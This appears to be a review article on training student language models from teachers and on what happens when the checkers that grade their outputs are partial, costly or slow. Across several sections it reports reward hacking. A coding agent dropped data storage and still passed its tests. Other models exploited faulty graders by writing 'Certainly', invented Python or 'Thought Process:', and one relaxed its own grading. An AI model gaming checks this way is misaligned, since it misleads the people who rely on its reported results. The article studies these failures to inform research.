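# Partly checkable work: how incomplete, costly or slow checking limits AI models that learn from stronger ones

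## What it means to check work only in part

A large language model is a program that writes text, computer code or mathematics one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one. Developers often train one such model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This training, usually called distillation, lets a company put much of a large model's skill into a smaller and cheaper one, or combine several specialist models into one.

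Some student models end up better than their teachers, and a checker can help make this possible, whereas imitation alone would seem to leave a student at its teacher's level or a little below. A checker, usually called a "verifier" in research papers, is anything that returns a verdict on an output, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, a program that verifies formal proofs, a second model acting as grader, or an experiment. Sums are easy to check because each has one right answer, which a computer can compare with the student's. There is no such key for the merit of an essay. Software, mathematical proof and experimental science fall in between. Their checks are useful, but they miss things, give wrong verdicts, cost money or take months.

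### Learning from a teacher and learning from a checker

In the simplest form of distillation the teacher writes answers and the student trains to reproduce them, token by token. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities as well. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. The written answer shows the student only "Canberra", while the probabilities also show which alternatives the teacher thought plausible. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training then tries to make small:

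loss = −Σ q(a) log π(a)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for the next token a, π(a) is the student's, and the sum is over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In both forms, a student that has seen only its teacher's solutions has no guidance after it makes a wrong step of its own, because those solutions don't show how to continue from that step. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and computing the teacher's probabilities along it. The student is still trained to agree with the teacher, so if the teacher is confidently wrong, the student is trained towards the same mistake.

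Reinforcement learning with a checker needs no teacher. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set out the standard loop. The model makes several attempts at the same task. The checker gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if it accepts the attempt and 0 if it rejects it. An update then makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so, and the loop starts again with another task. One common method decides how hard to push by comparing each attempt with its group:

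push = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries an equation eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every push is zero, so the model learns nothing from that equation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, made this approach popular. For mathematics, the model put its final answer in a box and a program compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases prepared in advance. This kind of training doesn't require showing the model a good solution, so the model can settle on a method its teacher never used, or on a bad one. Gupta and Joshi note that the update amplifies whatever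 the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### From exact answers to judgment

How far this kind of training can go depends on how well the task suits it. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy writes that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Wei lists five conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track real quality, and solutions can be ranked as better or worse. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well the task meets these conditions.

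The law is more a rule of thumb than a measured relationship. Wei supports it by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is partly circular because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to check are less likely to become popular.

Sums and sudoku puzzles are at one end of the range, because a short program can check them exactly. Work like open-ended conversation is at the other end. It has no reference answer, and its quality depends on human preferences that are expensive to collect at scale, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, explains that a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a reward model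 is an approximation, and the model in training can learn to exploit its errors.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the range more formally, by asking how much of the uncertainty about the right output the request itself removes. He calls that share R\* and splits what remains in two:

1 − R\* = δᵣ + δᵤ

More information could remove δᵣ, but nothing could remove δᵤ, because it comes from matters of taste. Arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification have neither gap, and Majumdar calls them fully verifiable. Code with an unclear specification and a medical diagnosis that awaits more tests are "ideally verifiable", since the missing information would settle whether they are correct. Creative writing is unverifiable.

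This helps separate work that has a right answer from work that does not, but it leaves out whether finding the answer is practical. Wei's example is a new diet. Anybody can propose one in a sentence, but learning whether it benefits a population would take years. For training, that practical difficulty matters as much as whether a right answer exists.

### Four ways a check can fall short

The first shortfall is low coverage, meaning that the checker examines only part of what people wanted. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent (a model that edits and runs software by itself) that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The resulting database passed the tests but was useless. Checking an answer against a key also reveals little about the reasoning because, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025)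 point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or a lucky error. Graders that use a checklist of requirements, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, can reward only what the checklist contains. When someone has written the requirement in a formal language, the corresponding problem is a specification gap, a difference between what the formal statement requires and what people meant.

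A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. For example, a checker that compares characters will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", which is a false negative. Low coverage is a common cause of false positives, as with the database above if the standard is what its owners wanted. False positives can also occur when a grading model reads the faulty line of an argument and approves it anyway, or when a test requires the wrong result.

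Youden's index, or J, summarises both kinds of error in a single number. It is the share of right outputs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts everything has a J of 0, because its verdict carries no information. J does not show whether the errors are random or systematic, meaning that they recur whenever an output has a certain feature. The distinction is important for training because a model can learn to produce such a feature.

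The cost per check matters because reinforcement learning uses so many checks. A single pass over 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each requires 80,000 verdicts. At one cent a verdict, that comes to $800. At $100 a verdict, which would be modest for a laboratory test, it comes to $8 million. Human checking also has to start over with each new reader. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once but each reader has to reconstruct it to verify it.

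Delay is the time between producing an output and learning the verdict. Slow checks are often expensive too, but not always. Checking whether a seed has sprouted costs almost nothing, but it means waiting a week or two. Running many slow checks at once gives more verdicts per month, but the model still has to wait for each verdict before using it to choose its next attempt.

People often accept one shortfall to reduce another. A chemist who cannot wait years to see whether a drug helps patients may instead measure how tightly it binds to its target in a dish. That measurement is a proxy, a stand-in for the result that matters. It reduces cost and delay but also coverage, since many molecules that bind well make bad medicines.

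### Software, proofs and experiments compared

Most real checks fall short in more than one of these ways. The table shows how four kinds of check typically compare. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a program called a proof assistant can verify each step.

| Kind of check | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Cost per check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Only the behaviour that somebody wrote a test for | Mostly false positives where tests are thin; false negatives where a test is faulty or too strict | Very low to run; good tests are laborious to write | Usually seconds or minutes |
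| Ordinary-language proofs, with a person or a model as reader | The whole argument in principle, though readers may pass quickly over routine-looking steps | Both: a reader can miss a gap or object to a sound step | High for an expert, much lower for a model | Days to months for an expert, minutes for a model |
| Machine-checked proofs | Every step of the formal proof, but not whether the formal statement is the intended one | Very rare for the formal statement; a specification gap can still let the wrong theorem through | Low to run; translation into the formal language is the hard part | Seconds to hours |
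| Laboratory experiments | The property measured, under the conditions of the experiment; often a proxy | Both, from noise, contamination or faulty instruments | High: materials, equipment and staff | Days to months; years for trials in patients |

Experiments look worst on cost and delay, but they also provide a check that does not depend on a model's judgment, which the table does not show. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds a stronger signal in systems that send their ideas to a laboratory than in software-only loops, some of which rely on the model's own judgment to accept a result. A model that assesses a molecule can share the errors of the model that proposed it, but those errors do not change how the molecule behaves in a test tube.

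These positions can change. Wei observes that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, every later check is quick. Better tools can do the same on a much larger scale, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair with help from Richard Taylor. The corrected proof ran to 129 pages. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a complete version that the proof assistant Lean had checked. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the 13 million lines in 11 days. A Lean proof must spell out every step, however trivial, so most of the effort had moved from reading the argument to translating it. A separate program confirmed that the formal statement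 matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, which guards against proving the wrong theorem.

Some software is making a similar move, from tests to proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Tests check selected inputs, while a proof covers every input its assumptions allow. But a proof covers only the stated property, so a library with proven security properties may still compute wrong results.

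Laboratory science is harder to speed up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical fields may speed up first, partly because validation takes much less work with Lean. It also describes efforts to use AI to match patients to clinical trials. That could shorten recruitment, but researchers must still wait for the treatment to act.

### What counts as overtaking

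A student overtakes its teacher when it outperforms the teacher, with both judged by a better standard than the checker used in training. The standard must be better because the student has had thousands of rounds to adapt to that checker, including its mistakes, while the teacher may have had none.

Suppose a teacher's programs pass the training tests on 60% of tasks, and all of those programs are correct. After reinforcement learning, the student's programs pass on 75% of tasks, but a third of those programs are incorrect. The student scores 15 points higher than the teacher on the tests, but it solves only 50% of tasks correctly, which is 10 points lower than the teacher.

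In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues had a model grade its own answers against checklists during training. In their simplest set-up, the model came to grade too leniently. Its score fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that uses fixed rules to check whether a model followed its instructions. The model's own grades could not have revealed this fall. For the same reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a trusted reward alongside the training reward.

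The better standard might be a much larger set of tests, a panel of experts, or a repeat of the experiment with a more direct measurement. It need not be perfect, but it should catch the kinds of errors that the training checker misses. Both models should face the same unfamiliar tasks with the same number of attempts. Each verdict can cost far more than one from the training checker, because a comparison may need only a few hundred verdicts where training needed tens of thousands. In a laboratory, even a few hundred may be too many to obtain, and with fewer, a small difference between student and teacher is hard to tell from luck.

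## How a student model can overtake its teacher

### Why imitation tends to stop at the teacher

The distillation loss can be split into two sums:

−Σ q(a) log π(a) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log [q(a) / π(a)]

The sum that contains only q depends on the teacher alone, so training the student cannot change it. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and positive otherwise. A student that reached the minimum would therefore give every answer, including the wrong ones, as often as its teacher does. If the teacher solves 30% of problems, the student would also solve 30%. On-policy distillation usually swaps the two models' roles in the divergence, but the minimum still occurs when their probabilities are equal.

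In practice, students never match their teachers exactly, and most end up below them, especially when they are much smaller. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that scored 59.7% on four mathematics competitions. After on-policy distillation, a student with 4 billion parameters scored 42.6% and one with 1.7 billion scored 23.1%.

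Students the same size as their teacher come much closer to matching it and sometimes score slightly higher. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.4% for a plainly distilled student whose teacher scored 46.4%, though this was a single training run. A student gains when it fails to copy some of its teacher's mistakes, but the loss doesn't make this more likely than failing to copy some of the teacher's successes.

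### Keeping only the answers a checker accepts

One way for a student to overtake its teacher is to train only on the teacher's successful attempts. The teacher tries each task several times, and a checker discards the failures.

Suppose the teacher succeeds in 30% of its tries at a task. The chance that eight independent tries all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so there is at least one success 94% of the time. With a perfect checker, the student almost always gets a correct answer to learn from, whereas a single unchecked answer would be correct only 30% of the time. If q(y) is the probability that the teacher writes the complete answer y, and r(y) is the checker's verdict of 1 or 0, the student now imitates

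q(y) r(y) / Σ q(y′) r(y′)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. These are the teacher's own probabilities with the rejected answers removed, and a student that matched them perfectly would succeed every time.

The 94% figure assumes that the teacher has a 30% chance of solving each task on each try. A teacher that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven also averages 30%, but extra tries don't help it. If a teacher has a 1% chance on a task, eight tries produce a correct answer only 8% of the time. Filtering therefore helps most on tasks that the teacher gets right some of the time.

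Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice and What to Trust*, measured the effect in image generation. The student was the text-to-image model SD3.5-Medium, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of the student on the same 1,000 prompts, such as "a dog below a table". One version learned from the teacher's first image for each prompt. The other learned from the first of up to 32 teacher images that an object-detecting checker accepted.

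A separate model then judged the student's and teacher's images for 1,400 new prompts about counting and position. The teacher scored 85.4. The student scored 56.8 before training, 84.8 after training on first images, and 90.5 after training on accepted images. Using accepted images instead of first images added 8.0 points on counting, where the teacher was weaker, and 3.4 on position. This fits the idea that the checker helped by removing the teacher's errors.

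On three public benchmarks, however, which also cover skills it had not practised, the student trained on accepted images scored below the teacher, though above the student trained on first images. It also learned errors that the checker had missed, a problem the next section discusses.

### Rewarding the student's own attempts

Filtering can only pass on answers the teacher wrote. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts does not have that limit, but the student must solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) reports that training stalls when every attempt in a group fails. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time. If it never produces a correct solution, even a perfect checker has nothing to reward.

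Groups without a useful signal are common. In an experiment in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026), about 65% of groups of four attempts were either all correct or all incorrect.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The score measures reliability when k is low and what the model can solve at all when k is high. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the base model, before any reinforcement learning, already produced correct answers when it had 128 or 1,024 tries. Reinforcement learning often raised the score for a single try without raising the score for many tries, which sometimes fell. It can fall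 because the model concentrates on its favoured solutions and loses some of its rarer ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that the standard method has this weakness, because the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward. But it argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training tasks, can give a model abilities its base model lacked. It counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of tries.

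*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines models' answers to find the source of the improvement. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the single-try score of a base model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%. If the training had only made the base model's already probable answers more probable, a sampling method that favours those answers should have had a similar effect. The researchers tried such a method on the base model, and it gained two or three points on an easier benchmark but nothing consistent on AIME.

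They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. The base model could evidently carry out nearly all the steps of a solution, but it didn't make a few important decisions on its own. The result falls somewhere between the two positions. The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model alone, and with 256 tries it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 61.4%.

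A student can overtake its teacher whichever side is right. Both models get the same number of tries, often just one, so the student can win by being more reliable. The dispute matters more for how much the student can improve. If it can only become more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves, it will need something else to solve harder ones, such as a teacher's examples or a series of easier tasks.

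### Going further in the teacher's direction

A third approach compares the teacher with an earlier version of itself. If reinforcement learning made the teacher use some token more often, the student can learn to use it more often still. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, and the student's target is

log π(a) = log q(a) + (λ − 1) [log q(a) − log p(a)] + constant

Here p(a) is the probability before the teacher's reinforcement learning, λ is the scaling factor, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary distillation. A higher value extends the change from p to q beyond q. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some step, and reinforcement learning raised one's probability from 40% to 60%. The student's target for that token would be about 65% with λ at 1.25 and 69% with λ at 1.5.

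In the main experiment the student was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Its two teachers were copies of the same model, one trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on programming. The table gives average scores on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
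| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student after ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student with λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

With λ at 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. The researchers attribute this to a high λ driving the student towards tokens that have a very large ratio of q to p for reasons unrelated to quality.

The student may have overtaken its teacher only because the teacher stopped training too early. Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 46.9, still below the student's 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation. But when they started from teachers trained for much longer, the student's lead in mathematics shrank to 0.3 points (52.2 against 51.9), and its lead in programming was 1.2 points.

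The method has also been less dependable when the student is smaller than the teacher. Yang and colleagues found that such students did better with it than with ordinary distillation but stayed far below their teacher. In Xu and colleagues' test, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 41.1% with the method and 42.7% with ordinary distillation.

The extrapolation step uses no checker itself, but it relies on checks made while both teachers were being trained. During reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher was rewarded only for a correct final answer, and the programming teacher only when its code passed every test. The difference between p and q largely reflects the results of those checks, so the student still depended on a checker to overtake its teacher. A coding agent specialised to one repository, discussed in a later section, comes closer to overtaking its teacher without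 a checker, as it matched its teacher without tests.

*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) tested what happens when checked rewards do not set the direction of training. The method has no separate teacher. The model does some reinforcement learning, extrapolates from its own latest change, and distils the result back into itself. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 62.7% on mathematics with this method, compared with 60.0% with reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers removed the reinforcement learning and extrapolated only from changes the model had made through self-distillation, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell to 2.4% within 60 steps, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit. That run repeatedly amplified the model's own previous changes, so it doesn't prove that every unchecked direction would fail.

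Large extrapolations could also do harm when rewards were checked. Li and colleagues extrapolated from different stages of a smaller model's reinforcement learning and measured the effect on AIME problems. At step 50, a scaling factor of 2 raised the score by 7.3 points. The same factor lowered it by 15 points at step 100, and by step 200 even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7. They therefore start with a factor of 1.2 and reduce it towards 1 during training.

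### Combining the teacher's preferences with a checker's verdict

A stronger teacher's word-by-word preferences can also make a student worse. Suppose a student is equally likely to choose a short algebraic method, which it completes correctly 20% of the time, and a longer method, which it completes correctly 60% of the time. Its teacher handles the algebra easily and chooses the short method 90% of the time. If the student copies that preference without getting better at algebra, its overall success rate falls from 40% to 24%.

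Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let S(a) be the chance that the student reaches a correct answer after choosing token a. If the student shifts its probabilities for that one choice slightly towards the teacher's, its success changes at the rate

Cov[log q(a) − log π(a), S(a)]

This covariance is positive if the student tends to succeed after choosing tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does. If it is negative, a small step towards the teacher reduces the divergence but also makes the student less likely to succeed. This result applies to a single choice with everything after it held fixed, whereas real training changes many choices at once.

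Simply combining the two kinds of training helps only a little. Shi and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning to distillation raised the average score from 64.71% to 64.75%, and Xu and colleagues found a gain of about one point. Several methods from 2026 instead use the checker's results to set how much weight the teacher gets.

The simplest of these methods make one decision for a whole task or answer. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the checker mark the teacher's own attempts at each task, then chooses whether the student learns from the teacher or from the checker alone. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a teacher may give high probability to a plausible wrong solution and low probability to a correct one that differs from its own approach. Their method uses the verdict on the student's answer to decide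 when to use the teacher's probabilities. With short answers, it scored 2.9 points higher than ordinary on-policy distillation.

Xu and colleagues adjust the teacher's influence more finely, strengthening its corrections where they agree with the verdict and weakening them where they do not. In an accepted answer, for instance, the student gives less weight to the teacher's objections. When the researchers shuffled the verdicts among the answers, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, so the benefit depended on matching each verdict to the answer it belonged to.

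*Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) lets the checker set the average credit for an answer and uses the teacher only to divide that credit among the answer's tokens. Shi and colleagues apply the idea to extrapolation. For each task, they calculate the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the teacher's preferences across the student's attempts. If the correlation is positive, they move the student's target beyond the teacher, and if it is negative, they move the target back towards the student's starting point.

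Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measure the effect on success more directly in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*. They make a trial update to the student, have a checker mark new attempts by the updated model, and calculate how each token's teacher signal affected the reward. They then undo the update and repeat it with new weights, which can strengthen, suppress or reverse each signal. A student with 4 billion parameters started at 52.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary distillation raised its score to 53.1%, reinforcement learning alone to 57.3%, and the weighted signals to 59.8%.

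The next table lists cases in which these combinations produced a student better than its teacher. All scores are averages on mathematics benchmarks with answer keys. Each study used its own set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Student and teacher size (billions of parameters) | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Distillation guided by a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
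| Xu and colleagues | 4 and 4 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 50.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 4 and 4 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.7 and 4 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.7 and 4 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Chen and Pang | 4 and 8 | 44.0 | 34.6 | 37.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 and 30 | 65.2 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

The checker helped in every row, but only students as large as their teachers overtook them. One smaller student came within 0.2 points of its teacher, and the others stayed between 5 and 11 points behind. More training of the same kind might not close these gaps, since Shi and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy on validation problems levelled off. A checker can identify a small model's correct attempts, but the model still has to be able to produce them.

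## What a checker's mistakes do to the student

### How many accepted outputs are right

Filtering a teacher's answers works very well when the checker is perfect. A real checker accepts some wrong answers, and the student learns to imitate those too. The image-generating student in the last section picked up errors this way. How many wrong answers get through depends partly on the checker and partly on how often the model succeeds.

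Let p be the model's success rate on a task, T the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Of all the outputs, a fraction Tp is right and accepted, and a fraction F(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. Therefore

share of accepted outputs that are right = Tp / [Tp + F(1 − p)]

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and a model succeeds 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, the checker accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 70% of the accepted outputs are right. On a harder task, where the model succeeds 2% of the time, the same checker accepts 19 of the 20 right outputs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the accepted outputs are right.

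The checker is equally accurate on both tasks and multiplies the odds of an output being right by T/F, or 9.5, but on the harder task the odds start at 1 to 49. These low starting odds matter because a student has the most room to beat its teacher on tasks where the teacher seldom succeeds.

On such tasks, false positives do much more harm than false negatives. If the checker in the example accepted every right output, the share on the harder task would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it accepted 1% of wrong outputs instead of 10%, the share would rise to 66%. J, which is T minus F, does not reflect this difference. The checker in the example has a J of 0.85. A checker that accepts 85% of right outputs and no wrong ones has the same J, but everything it accepts is right.

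### Why trying again has a ceiling

Developers often let a model keep trying until an output passes the checker. Extra tries make a pass more likely, but they don't make the passing output more likely to be correct. Each try has the same chances as the one before, so the formula gives the probability that the passing output is correct, however many tries it took. For the harder task above, that probability is 16%.

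Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, also give the average number of tries before something passes:

1 / [Tp + F(1 − p)]

This comes to between eight and nine tries for the harder task, compared with 50 for a perfect checker. The imperfect checker finishes sooner because it usually stops at a wrong answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early demonstration of the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests for the same problems as the better standard. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

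Several weaker models could not have matched the single-try score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many tries they had. Stroebl and colleagues then penalized each wrong program that passed four times as much as they rewarded a right one. Even with free computing, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Models pass the easy tasks within a few tries, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false. The models are now old, but the formula applies to any model whose checker accepts some wrong outputs.

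A stricter checker can raise the ceiling. Many checkers give a score, and demanding a higher score lowers both T and F. The ceiling then depends on the ratio T/F at the strictest settings. If some right outputs still pass when no wrong ones do, retrying can reach 100% accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a few tries generally cannot predict the ceiling, because a few tries correspond to lenient settings, where the ratio may be different. On one school mathematics question, the checkers they compared gave similar accuracy with few tries but different accuracy with more. A pilot with few tries may therefore fail to show which of two checkers is better.

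### Random errors during training

Reinforcement learning applies a checker's verdicts thousands of times and changes the model in between. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what happens if the checker's errors are random, so that each right output passes with probability T and each wrong one with probability F, independently each time.

The argument starts from the push that each attempt receives under the formula given earlier, with σ for the standard deviation. With large groups, the mean reward is Tp + F(1 − p). Right outputs earn T on average and wrong outputs earn F, so their average pushes are

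right outputs: (1 − p) J / σ

wrong outputs: −p J / σ

For the checker in the example and a success rate of 20%, these come to about +1.5 and −0.4. If J is positive, training makes right outputs more probable and wrong ones less so. If J is zero, the pushes average out to nothing, and if J is negative, their signs swap and wrong outputs spread. The success rate changes with training time t according to

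dp/dt = η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the size of each update. When p is between 0 and 1, every term except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. The squared terms make progress slow when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

On this account, any checker with a positive J eventually brings the model to a 100% success rate. A worse checker only slows the learning, and with a J of 0.5 the model needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

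This result is compatible with the ceiling on retrying because the two rest on different assumptions about the checker's errors. Suppose the checker examines each accepted output from the easier task a second time. If its errors are random, the odds that an accepted output is right multiply by 9.5 again, and the share of right outputs rises from 70% to 96%. If it repeats its earlier mistakes, everything that passed once passes again, and the share stays at 70%. Dorner and colleagues prove a matching result for reinforcement learning, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the best model under a checker with fixed verdicts approaches the same mix of right and wrong outputs that retrying would give.

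Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python programming. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 problems and reversed some of the test suite's verdicts at random. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first try after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the share was about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Problems solved |
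|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. A checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still helped, but one slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained with noisy checkers would have caught up.

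The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, and the model did worse when the errors were false positives. This may be because of σ, which is small when a checker accepts very few outputs, so each accepted output gets a large push. A right output stands out less when the checker accepts most of them.

Random errors can also permanently limit the student's success rate. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equations predict that the success rate will level off below 100%, at a value that depends on J, and that further training will not raise it. Models also differ in how well they tolerate errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J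 was still 0.4.

### Errors that a student can learn to produce

Real checkers tend to make systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such errors by having models add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This task is simple enough to mark exactly, so the researchers built faults into the training checker and used an exact checker to track the models' true performance.

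They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four attempts at each question. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that the models answered correctly.

| Training checker | Outcome | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | Ideal | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
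| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predicted. Models learned more slowly than with an exact checker but ended at a similar level. But OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers.

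Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if the checker rejects everything on some topic, a model cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that topic.

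In a plateau, the true score rises and then levels off too low. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer. Nearly every attempt then got the same reward, so the model was no longer rewarded for becoming more precise. The "Certainly" checker had a similar effect. The model learned to begin with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly, but it got the same reward whether or not the answer was right. The plateaus represent less learning than the table suggests, because untrained Qwen reached 53.3% just by sampling less randomly.

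In a collapse, the model loses ability it already had. The model trained with the "python" checker wrote text that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. It couldn't run the code, so its answers were nearly always wrong, but the checker accepted them all.

The pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three repetitions and in an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. Deliberately planted faults are cruder than most real ones, but models have found comparable faults by themselves. Gupta and Joshi report on a language-model grader that tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another grader, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

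*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) finds the same kind of harm in a different task, explaining decisions made by a set of coded rules. Models with 4 billion parameters trained on flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt. In every repeated run, training on one checker that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker, and another flawed checker did more damage. Faults in real test suites may be harder to exploit, and a later section examines this through a trial of weak and strong tests.

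### Why the average error rate does not predict the outcome

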